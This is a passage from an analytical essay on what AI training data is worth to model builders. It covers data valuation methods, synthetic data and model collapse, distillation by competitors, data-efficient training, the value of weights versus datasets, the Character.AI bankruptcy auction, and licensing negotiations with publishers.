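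Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, applies the Shapley value to training data, so it can account for overlap between sources. Calculating it exactly requires training a separate model for every possible group of sources. Ten sources can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and twenty can form more than a million. Ghorbani and Zou reduced the work by adding examples in randomly sampled orders and stopping early in each order, once further examples hardly changed the score.

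A later version, *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), calculates the shares at each step of training and adds them up, which makes the method practical for pretraining. But the shares describe only the run that took place, not how well the builder could have done by replacing a source with something else.

Checking these estimates on the largest commercial models would require the retraining that the methods are meant to avoid. The estimates seem good enough for finding the examples behind a particular answer or choosing better training data. Using them to divide billions of dollars would require much more confidence in the exact numbers, and owners who received little would have good grounds to challenge them.

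### Sources that are harder to lose

Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, accept that one work adds close to nothing to a large general model, but argue that value can come from how works are combined, how recent they are, and whether anyone else has them. The removal experiments similarly suggest that a source matters more when little in the remaining text can replace it.

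The value of a single source is clearest in languages with little text. Suppose a publisher owns a tenth of all the Norwegian text available for training. If we apply the earlier formula to Norwegian alone, removing that tenth raises the removable loss by about 3%. The same archive would be a tiny fraction of a worldwide corpus, and removing it would barely change the results of an English test. Models can carry some knowledge over from English, which reduces the loss, but English text is a poor guide to Norwegian idiom or local politics.

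The biomedical results suggest that specialist fields work in much the same way. A publisher's share of all text matters less than its share of the text on the subject customers ask about. General benchmarks can therefore miss a publisher's contribution entirely. A legal publisher's archive may be essential to a company building a model for lawyers, even if it does nothing for the model's score on a school-level science test.

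Fresh news has no substitute at first, because a model can't learn about an event before someone reports it. That advantage often fades quickly, since other outlets repeat the main facts. Exclusive investigations and local reporting keep their advantage longer. The value of an old news archive depends on how much of it survives elsewhere.

Meta's internal documents show that it thought along these lines. Its lawyers described licensing as a "surgical lever" for getting relatively small amounts of necessary data that it couldn't obtain otherwise. The authors' lawyers quoted another document, from June 2024, in which Meta aimed to get 10–20% of the text for Llama 4 from licensing. A fifth of the text is not a small amount, so Meta seems to have expected the small amounts it licensed to add up.

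According to the same document, *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, Meta compared publishers' catalogues with the books it had already taken from a shadow library, and planned to approach only the publishers with the most missing titles. This is a logical way to measure marginal contribution, since a second copy of a book adds nothing. But it means that a book's measured value fell to zero once Meta had a pirated copy. Any removal experiment starts from an existing collection, and an owner whose work is already in that collection without payment will look less valuable than one whose work is not.

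## Can the data be replaced?

A builder that can't get one publisher's text can often buy another's or use openly licensed work, but both are still other people's writing. A builder can also reduce its need for human writing by having a model write the text, copying the answers of a competitor's model, training on tasks that a program can mark, or getting more out of the text it already has. All four methods still depend on some human material, but this matters to a content owner only if they depend on the material that owner has to sell.

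### Having a model write the text

Developers make synthetic text in two main ways. In rewriting, a model converts a real document into another form, such as an encyclopaedia entry or a list of questions and answers. In generation, the model writes something new when given only a topic. The facts in a rewritten page come from the original document, while those in a generated page come from what the model had already learned and stored in its weights.

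Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared two kinds of synthetic data with ordinary web text. A model with 7 billion weights rewrote web pages and wrote textbook chapters on subjects suggested by random keywords from the web. The researchers then trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion weights, on various mixtures of these texts and measured how well each model predicted human-written text.

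Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on the web pages they came from, and training on generated textbooks alone was notably worse. But a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds original pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when there was plenty of data. The best share of rewritten text settled at about 30%. The web pages in this comparison were unfiltered, so some of the gain may come from cleaning up bad pages, and a builder could also get that gain by discarding them.

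Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, ran a similar experiment with well-filtered pages. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) rewrote educational web pages in four forms and trained small models on the results. The table shows average scores out of 100 on twelve benchmarks. Models trained on the original pages scored 11.82, and models trained on DCLM, the best human-written corpus in the comparison, scored 13.77.

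| Form of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding original pages helped every time, mainly on tests of everyday common sense. The Comma models, trained on little casual web writing, were also weak on these tests. In another experiment, scores peaked when 60–80% of the text was synthetic, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend, probably because benchmark questions look more like rewritten word problems than ordinary prose. Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of their gains may reflect this resemblance.

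Rewriting existing text with a model is very cheap. Niklaus and colleagues produced a dataset of 486 billion tokens this way in about 14,700 hours of chip time, which would cost around $37,000 at $2.50 an hour. Writing that much text by hand would cost about $800 million at the typing speed and wage that Kandpal and Raffel assumed. (Raffel worked on both papers.) But the rewriting started from millions of pages that people had already written, so the $37,000 is the cost of expanding an existing corpus rather than replacing it.

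A builder doesn't need an advanced model for this work. In the Hugging Face experiment, a rewriter with 1 billion weights did as well as one with 27 billion. Varied output mattered more than following instructions closely. When the researchers asked for a mathematics problem with a solution, Alibaba's Qwen3 always gave both, while Hugging Face's own SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. Models nevertheless learned more from SmolLM2's text, which was less repetitive. Out of 1,000 samples, 115 of Qwen3's began with the same introduction, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times.

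Rewriting makes poor pages more useful for training. A mixture of good pages and rewritten poor ones scored 12.99, higher than good pages alone. This weakens publishers whose main advantage is clear, well-edited prose, because a small model can now supply much of it. But publishers whose pages contain information that is hard to find elsewhere may gain, because a model builder can turn each page into several useful training examples. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), every synthetic text starts from a real document, and the originals stay in the training mixture.

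### When models get worse on their own output

When each model trains on text from the one before it, quality can decline from one generation to the next. Researchers call this model collapse. A word that appears once in every million words of human writing may by chance appear less often in a model's output, or not at all, and the next model can't learn a word that is missing from its training data. Errors also build up, because each model copies the previous one's mistakes and adds its own.

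Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that the effect of training on generated data depends heavily on whether the original data is kept. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories, then had each model write an equally large collection to help train the next model from scratch. Loss rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

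They also worked out why, using a much simpler kind of model that fits a straight-line relationship to data. If the first model has a squared error of *e* and new data replaces old, the error after *n* generations is *n* × *e*, which grows without limit. If all the data stays in the pool, the error is

*e* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds about 1.65*e*. By the tenth generation, new data makes up only a tenth of the pool, so its errors have a tenth of the effect, and squaring turns that into a hundredth.

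The experiment is weaker evidence about human writing than it seems, because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories. A fixed starting collection protected the later models, regardless of who wrote it. In a test on photographs of faces, keeping the original data greatly slowed the rise in errors but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated pictures. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who think that accumulating data only delays the decline.

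On the real web, people keep publishing new work, but a builder often can't tell it from machine-written text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied this situation with a simple statistical model that estimates the average and spread of a bell curve. In each round, some new data comes from the true curve and the rest from the latest estimate. Let *r* be the real share of a round's new data and *w* the share of the whole pool that this new data makes up. The estimates approach the truth exactly when the sum

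*r*₁*w*₁ + *r*₂*w*₂ + *r*₃*w*₃ + …

grows without limit. With equal batches, *w* shrinks roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and those fractions add up to infinity. Any constant real share, even 1%, is therefore enough in the end. If the real share itself shrinks as fast as *w* does, the sum stays finite and the estimates never settle on the truth.

However, this can take a long time. Learning goes at its normal pace while less than half of each batch is synthetic, but slows when the share is higher. In this model, if nine-tenths is synthetic, halving the squared error eventually takes about 32 times as much data, instead of twice as much. A builder would therefore benefit from being able to identify human writing. This could help the owners of archives from before 2022, which contain very little machine-written text.

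One round of training on synthetic text can also cause harm, depending on the text. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse when they used rewritten pages, probably because each one was based on a human text, but generated textbooks produced the pattern that collapse theories predict. The risk is therefore greatest when a builder discards its original data and relies on freely generated text for several generations of models, which few builders have reason to do. The theory of collapse supports content owners' argument that builders need a continuing supply of human writing, but it doesn't show that these particular owners must provide it.

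### Learning from a competitor's model

Distillation uses a stronger model, the teacher, to train another, the student. An early success was DistilBERT, which Hugging Face made in 2019 from Google's language model BERT. According to the research group Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 40% fewer weights and about 3% of the training compute.

The saving comes from richer feedback. If a training passage reads "She poured a cup of tea" and the last word is hidden, the text gives one right answer. A teacher model gives a probability for every word, perhaps 50% for "tea", 35% for "coffee" and almost none for "gravel", so the student learns from one passage which words fit. The 3% leaves out the training of BERT itself, which had to happen first. DistilBERT trained on the same books and encyclopaedia articles as BERT, so its teacher replaced compute rather than data.

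A competitor that wants to distill a commercial chatbot usually can't see the model's probabilities, so it sends the chatbot many thousands of prompts, saves the written answers and trains its own model on them. The answers replace examples that the competitor would otherwise have to commission from programmers, lawyers or other specialists.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies took billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, often through intermediaries that hid the source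 of the requests. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to its use in breach of the American companies' terms and call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

The Chinese embassy in Washington had dismissed similar White House claims earlier in the year as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. It had also responded to such accusations by saying that Beijing attaches importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reports that in talks in July Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as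 the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

According to the advisory, DeepSeek took data from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, so the advisory's details need some care. Its figure of billions of tokens also suggests that distillation replaced only part of the training data. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.03% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen3. That is far too little to replace pretraining text, though it could easily supply most of the expensive examples for post-training. Even if every accusation is true, the Chinese companies still needed a vast amount of ordinary human writing.

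Distillation nevertheless creates a problem for anyone selling data, because a finished model is also a source of data. Suppose a builder pays a publisher for exclusive use of its engineering manuals. A competitor can subscribe to the builder's chatbot, ask it 100,000 questions about pumps and turbines, and train on the answers. The competitor gets part of the manuals' value without paying the publisher, which loses a possible customer. The builder also loses some of its exclusivity and should be willing to pay less for it next time.

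Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. If those Chinese models learned from American ones, anyone who downloads the weights can get some of what American companies paid for.

However, the competitor learns only from the answers to questions it thinks to ask, and it also copies the chatbot's mistakes. The US agencies recommend that companies watch for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But a company that blocks too many questions will annoy its customers, since honest and dishonest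 users often ask for the same things.

### Tasks that a program can mark

Distillation still needs good answers that already exist, but with reinforcement learning a model can find them for itself. AI companies give the model an environment, which consists of a task, a workspace where it can act, and a program that marks the result. For a programming task, the workspace might be a copy of a real software project with a fault in it. The model can read and edit the files, and the marking program then runs tests to check whether the fault is gone.

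Suppose the model tries a task 16 times and 4 attempts pass. The training algorithm makes the steps in those 4 more likely and the steps in the other 12 less likely, and the model then tries the task again or moves on to another. Nobody has to write a solution. Once someone has built the environment, the model can practise in it for as long as the company is willing to pay for compute.

DeepSeek demonstrated this method in January 2025 with R1-Zero, a model it gave no worked solutions at that stage of training. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. However, R1-Zero started from a pretrained model, which may already have learned from American models if the US agencies are right.

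The head start from pretraining matters a great deal because human writing makes early successes common enough to learn from. A model that solves a task once in 10 attempts soon has a success to learn from, while one that succeeds once in 100,000 would need about 100,000 attempts, on average, to produce its first useful example.

AI companies build some environments themselves and buy others from outside suppliers. The start-up Mechanize specialises in environments, and the larger firms that recruit experts to write training material also supply tasks and marking criteria. Epoch AI's post puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic, which includes environments, in the billions of dollars.

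Some existing material converts easily into tasks. Public software projects have records of old bugs, their fixes and the tests that confirmed the fixes. Exam boards have questions with official answers. Owners of such material have something useful to sell, but a publisher of fully worked solutions may earn less than before, because a model builder now needs only the question and the final answer.

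Reinforcement learning is harder to use as a substitute for novels and newspaper articles, since no simple program can judge whether a story is moving or an article is fair. A company can use another model as the judge, but that model was itself trained on human writing and ratings. The owners of creative work therefore keep more of their importance, though AI companies may spend less on fiction and journalism than on programming.

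### Getting more from the same text

Developers can also train a model on the same data more than once. Kandpal and Raffel noted that four passes do little harm, but *q0* (2026) reports that each further pass helps less. With too many passes, an ordinary language model overfits, meaning it memorises particular passages and gets worse at predicting new ones.

Ni, Liu and colleagues got much further with a different training task in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025). An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model sees a passage with random tokens hidden and learns to fill them in, much as an image generator learns to remove noise. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model rarely sees the same exercise twice.

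The researchers trained both ordinary and diffusion models on 1 billion tokens, the equivalent of about 7,700 books, going through the text 96 times. As the ordinary models grew from 1 billion to 8 billion weights, they got worse, because the larger ones overfitted sooner. The diffusion models improved with size, and even the smallest beat every ordinary model. In another comparison, a diffusion model trained on 500 million tokens performed about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion.

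Diffusion models need less data, but Ni and colleagues estimate that they need more than 100 times as much training compute to reach their full potential. In a longer run of 480 passes over the same billion tokens, a diffusion model scored 56% on a test of common sense, compared with 41% for an ordinary model. On the MMLU exam questions, the diffusion model scored 33% and the ordinary model 29%, while guessing would give 25%. The repeated training seems to have taught the diffusion model a lot about how everyday situations unfold, but few of the facts needed for exams.

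In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced most of the benefit to hiding random tokens rather than to diffusion itself. They found that ordinary models could match it with other protections against memorising, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. After 120 passes over 3 billion tokens, an ordinary model averaged 46.8% on six benchmarks, a diffusion model 48.1%, and an ordinary model with dropout 51.3%. Ni and colleagues had found that dropout helped but did not close the gap, so the result evidently depends on the settings.

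Another protection is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, making it harder for a network to memorise. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a loss of 3.88 for an ordinary model and 3.60 for a diffusion model with the usual amount of weight decay. With much stronger weight decay, the ordinary model's loss fell to 3.42 and the diffusion model's to 3.48. They conclude that earlier comparisons mostly reflected too little weight decay in the ordinary models. Both kinds of model typically use the transformer, so the gain comes from the training algorithm, not from the architecture or better data.

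A Stanford team asked how far such methods could go if compute were free. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text. With customary settings, adding passes or weights eventually made their models worse. With weight decay up to 30 times the usual amount, larger models kept improving, and the loss followed the curve

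*L* = 3.43 + 0.05 / *N*^1.02

where *N* is the number of weights in billions. On this curve, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models did better, with an estimated limit of 3.27. The models in such a group learn somewhat different things from the same text, because each starts from different random weights.

The team estimated that larger models, combined in larger groups, could match the standard method's best result with 5.17 times less data. That estimate comes from extending the curves to infinite size, but some of the gain is available at ordinary sizes. The researchers distilled a group of eight models into a single one that kept 83% of the group's benefit. In a more practical test, they gave a pretrained model further training in mathematics, and their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual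 method did with 73 billion.

These results count against Betker's claim that a model's behaviour depends on the dataset and "nothing else". Most competent methods produce similar models when text is plentiful, but when it is scarce, the same few hundred million tokens can produce a good model or a bad one, depending on how the builder trains it.

They also reduce the value of each source. In the earlier formula for the effect of text, a method that makes each token count as 5.17 cuts the removable loss by about 37%, and the harm from losing any one archive falls by the same proportion. A builder could instead discard four-fifths of its text and have the same loss as before. These estimates assume that a saving measured on 200 million tokens would hold for trillions, which Kim and colleagues' projections support but nobody has tested.

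Most of these methods need too much extra compute for the largest models. Making 96 passes over 36 trillion tokens would cost 96 times as much as making one. But the methods cost very little on a small specialist corpus. Training a model with 1 billion weights for 96 passes over 1 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly $1,000 of chip time at $2.50 an hour. Data-efficient training is therefore most useful for languages and subjects with little text, where owners otherwise have their strongest claim to being irreplaceable. A Norwegian publisher may lose bargaining power if a builder can teach a model good Norwegian with a fifth of the text it once needed. A medical publisher is safer if its journals report results that appear nowhere else, because a model can't learn a drug trial's results from text that never mentions the trial, however many passes it makes.

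## What is a trained model worth without its dataset?

Suppose two partners who built a chatbot split up, and one keeps the weights while the other keeps the training data. The first can start selling the chatbot the next day, while the second needs perhaps $40 million of computing and several months to train a model to sell. When customers expect a better model a year later, the second partner already has data to train one, but the first has to start collecting it.

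The fourth premise in the case for data is that a model is worth little without its dataset, because designs are public while builders keep their datasets private. The example suggests that this is wrong about the current year's income and more plausible about the next year's. How plausible it is depends on what a builder needs the original data for and how quickly old weights lose value.

### What each can do without the other

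| Task | With the weights alone | With the dataset alone |
|---|---|---|
| Run a paid service | Yes, immediately | Only after a full training run |
| Adapt the model to a customer's needs | Yes, by fine-tuning | Only after a full training run |
| Teach another model by distillation | Yes | No, because there is no teacher yet |
| Move to a better architecture | Partly, through distillation | Yes |
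| Bring the model up to date | Yes, with some loss of older knowledge | Yes, by adding new text and retraining |
| Remove a disputed source | Unreliably | Yes, by deleting it and retraining |
| Show that owners gave permission | No | Yes, if the builder kept the licences |

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of new examples. A law firm could fine-tune an open-weight model on its own contracts for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

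Weights work only in the architecture they were trained in, so nobody can copy them from a transformer into a state-space model. A developer can use distillation, which trains the new model on the old one's outputs, but this also carries over the old model's mistakes.

A builder rarely needs the exact original dataset to update a trained model, because the old weights can be trained further on recent documents. The network tends to lose some of what it learned earlier, since changes that suit the new text disturb weights that older abilities rely on. Mixing in some of the original data limits the loss, and other text of the same kind usually works too.

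Removing a source's influence from a trained model is difficult. Engineers can try "machine unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress particular knowledge, but researchers have often recovered that knowledge with a little more training. Deleting the source from the dataset and retraining from scratch is more reliable, but the builder has to pay for the whole run again.

The dataset is also weak proof of permission to use the data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that nobody can establish the legal status of data by inspecting it, and that doubts can remain even after an investigation. The useful evidence is in the contracts. Without them, a dataset full of unlicensed books is mainly useful as evidence for potential plaintiffs.

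### The dispute over "open source AI"

Software counts as open source if anyone may use, study, change and share it, which requires access to the source code, the version that programmers edit. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, decided that developers of open-source AI must release the weights and the code, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They need not release the data itself. The Free Software Foundation, a campaigning group, was stricter that month, saying that a machine-learning program is not free unless its training data is free as well.

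Much of the argument is about what people need to modify a model. *Training data access*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, describes a conversation with a developer who had insisted that "we need the data". When questioned further, he explained that he didn't need the original dataset to modify Llama 2 or Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. He lacked good data for his own projects, and assembling it was slow, expensive and legally uncertain. He therefore wanted companies to release more large, high-quality datasets that he could use with existing models.

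This is a secondhand account of one developer's experience, but it fits common practice, since people have published thousands of modified versions of Llama without seeing Meta's data. It counts against the fourth premise, because the weights were useful to him without the dataset. It also gives some support to the wider case for data, because good data was what he couldn't get.

The stricter definition makes more sense for checking a model than for changing it. A researcher can't reliably tell from the weights whether a model saw the test questions during training, or whether its builder copied a pirated library.

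### Why builders publish weights and hide datasets

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released model weights but not the training data, which suggests they consider the data more valuable. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withhold the weights of their leading models, along with much of the design. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for giving no details of the architecture, hardware, training method or dataset. The claim that designs are public therefore holds for open-weight models but not for the leading closed ones.

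Some companies that give away their models' weights earn their money elsewhere. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Releasing Llama therefore cost Meta little revenue, however much the weights were worth to others.

Companies that keep their training data secret may be protecting a competitive advantage or protecting themselves from lawsuits. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the competitive reason to The Verge when GPT-4 came out. He called training data "technology" and said OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of weights.

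Meta's conduct is better evidence that developers withhold their datasets for legal reasons. Its paper on the first Llama model, in February 2023, named the Books3 collection as a source, and Sarah Silverman and other authors relied on that disclosure when they sued Meta in July. The Llama 2 paper, published later that month, mentioned only a new mix of publicly available sources. Internal documents from the lawsuit show that Meta employees planned not to disclose any use of the pirated library LibGen and worried that press coverage of a pirated dataset would weaken the company's position with regulators.

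In 2024 Meta revealed the rough composition of Llama 3's training text: half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Those proportions are useful to competitors, but Meta withheld the names of the sources, which copyright owners would want. Fear of lawsuits therefore seems to be at least as important as competition in keeping pretraining text secret.

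Builders also withhold the data they commission from experts. They have paid for this data and normally hold the rights to it, so publishing it would carry little copyright risk. Competition is the more natural explanation for this secrecy.

### When a regulator orders a model's destruction

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes made companies destroy models along with data they obtained improperly. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, whose photo-storage app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition models. Everalbum had to delete those models and the photos of customers who had closed their accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any models it had built from data that its Kurbo diet app had illegally collected from children.

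Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, argued in the Everalbum case that earlier settlements had let offenders keep algorithms that drew much of their value from the data. His argument supports the content owners' view that the value comes from the data, but it also implies that a model keeps that value after the data is deleted, so deleting the data alone is not enough punishment.

These orders also give companies a reason to keep good records. A company that still has its dataset and knows where each part came from can remove the offending part and train a replacement, but one with only the weights may lose the entire model.

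The Everalbum and Kurbo models were specialised and much cheaper to rebuild than a leading chatbot. Agreements over larger models have been less strict. When Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books in 2025, it agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to destroy its models.

### How quickly weights and datasets lose value

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, an answer that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year and less than a cent in two.

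One of their examples is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for four hundredths of a cent. Anyone who bought the o3 weights to sell answers of that quality would have faced a competitor 725 times cheaper.

The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter. Two years later, it falls about half as fast. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. If so, the company earns most of the money from a set of weights in the first months.

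*The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year and cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Weights probably lose value more slowly than these figures suggest, because some of the fall comes from cheaper chips and better software, which also make old models cheaper to run. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's post, Nils Lehr adds that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, so subsidy may explain some of the fall.

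Free models also push down the value of old weights. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer's graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) thinks this threatens leading companies less than it seems to, because their newer models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. These falling costs may protect a company that keeps releasing new models, but they further reduce the value of an old one.

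Datasets seem to age more slowly. In the experiment by Dwarkesh Patel's team, newer public corpora cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so a builder using last year's corpus would need about 50% more compute. The 1.5 measures training compute and the 13 measures the cost of an answer, so they are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large. The web archive behind most of those corpora even became more valuable over time, as researchers found better ways to filter it.

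Data can still become obsolete, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note. Reinforcement learning tasks can become obsolete especially quickly, because a model that passes a task on every attempt has little left to learn from it. If a builder spends $10 million on programming tasks for this year's model, next year's model may already be able to do most of them. An archive of medical journals, by contrast, will probably stay useful for many generations of models.

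### What builders spend on data

AI developers now pay a great deal for new data. Mercor, which recruits experts to write training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The figure comes from a financial document obtained by The Information and reported by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of this revenue came from companies that build large general-purpose models. By June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year. Two older suppliers, Surge AI and Scale AI, each had revenue of roughly $1 billion a year by 2025.

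Single items of training data can be expensive too. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate to attorneys. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that a record of one user working through a task can fetch 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) in China. It also describes the founder of a profitable app who asked a friend at DeepSeek for advice on technical trends. The friend suggested giving up the product and selling the app's data.

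Compute still costs far more than data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Mercor's sales to all model builders in the first half of the year came to about $560 million, less than 3% of what Anthropic would spend in six months at that rate. Will DePue's estimate for all outside data suppliers, $7 billion a year, is less than a fifth of what Anthropic alone would spend on compute in a year at that rate. The gap may also be growing, since Mercor's first-half revenue rose 70% in a year while Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year.

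However, Anthropic's bill covers answering customers' questions as well as training. Spending on data suppliers also leaves out most of the text that models learn from, because builders took it from the web without paying. The comparison counts only what builders have to pay for, so it is a poor guide to what they could do without.

Mercor, a data supplier, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts who produce the data, and its gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 was 33%. Most of the price therefore covers the cost of production, and at most a third is profit from scarcity. Buyers are also getting stricter. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese builders now train models with and without purchased data to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

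### Compute, customers and distribution

Some analysts think commercial value comes mainly from compute, rather than from data or design. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", while accepting that data and new algorithms are important. A company with more chips can train a larger model, test more designs and generate more synthetic data, so an advantage in compute can become an advantage in design and data.

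Others emphasise customers, because the leading models have become so similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. Against DeepSeek's model, with 1,424 points, the figure would be only about 61%. Stanford HAI concludes that competition is shifting towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields.

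If users can barely tell the models apart, many will choose the cheapest one or the one already on their phone. In *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, Mohamed advises government agencies not to begin by asking which model to use, because organisations swap models every few months. Mohamed works for Scale AI, which sells other parts of AI systems, but the claim fits the evidence on how quickly weights lose value.

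A large customer base can outlast many models. It also keeps supplying the builder with new data, as Radsch argues, so an advantage in distribution may partly become an advantage in data.

### The auction of Character.AI

Buyers rarely price a company's code, staff, models and users separately, but a bankruptcy in late 2026 came close to doing so. Investors once valued Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, at more than $1 billion. When it filed for bankruptcy in October, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

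| Buyer | What the buyer gets | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Disney | A non-exclusive licence to code and patents, and certain legal claims | $20 million |
| Disney | About 65 employees | About $180 million over three years |
| Smirks and Pangs | The app, brand, finished models, and users' accounts and chats | More than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash |

Character.AI announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sales still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. The $180m figure for employees comes from court papers described in Rijo (2026), *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company*. Disney's licence covers the code for training models, keeping them safe and serving them to users, but not the finished models or the chats.

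Disney evidently cared most about being able to build the next model, and expected that ability to come mainly from people. It left behind both the dataset and the weights, which is some evidence against the view that the dataset is the main asset. But the $180 million pays for future work, so it isn't directly comparable with a purchase price. Disney also sells to families, so it had good reason to avoid a collection of private chats.

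The low price for everything else is also a poor measure of what models or data are worth in general. Character.ai's banker approached 28 potential buyers, received one unusable offer, and blamed lawsuits and regulation (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). The cash in the winning bid would cover only about three months of losses.

Attorneys general from 42 states objected to the sale of the chats, arguing that the company had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). An opening bid of $10 million depended on a court order letting the chats move without users' further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI says that the buyer wants the chats so that existing users can carry on where they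 left off, and that no data from users under 18 will move. If so, the buyer was paying for a working service, and the price is weak evidence of what the chats would be worth for training.

A large audience did not make the company valuable either. Character.AI had about 21 million accounts in the United States, roughly 2 million of them held by minors. The winning bid, which also covered the brand and the models, came to less than $2 per adult account because the company was spending millions more each month than its users brought in.

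## How content owners and model builders bargain

When a publisher and a model builder negotiate a licence, the price depends heavily on what each would do without one. The builder might train on other text, copy the archive anyway or release a weaker model. The publisher might sue or carry on as before. A party's outside option is what it would get if the talks failed, and no sensible party accepts less. The two sides therefore bargain over the gain, the amount by which a deal raises their total income.

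### Splitting the gain

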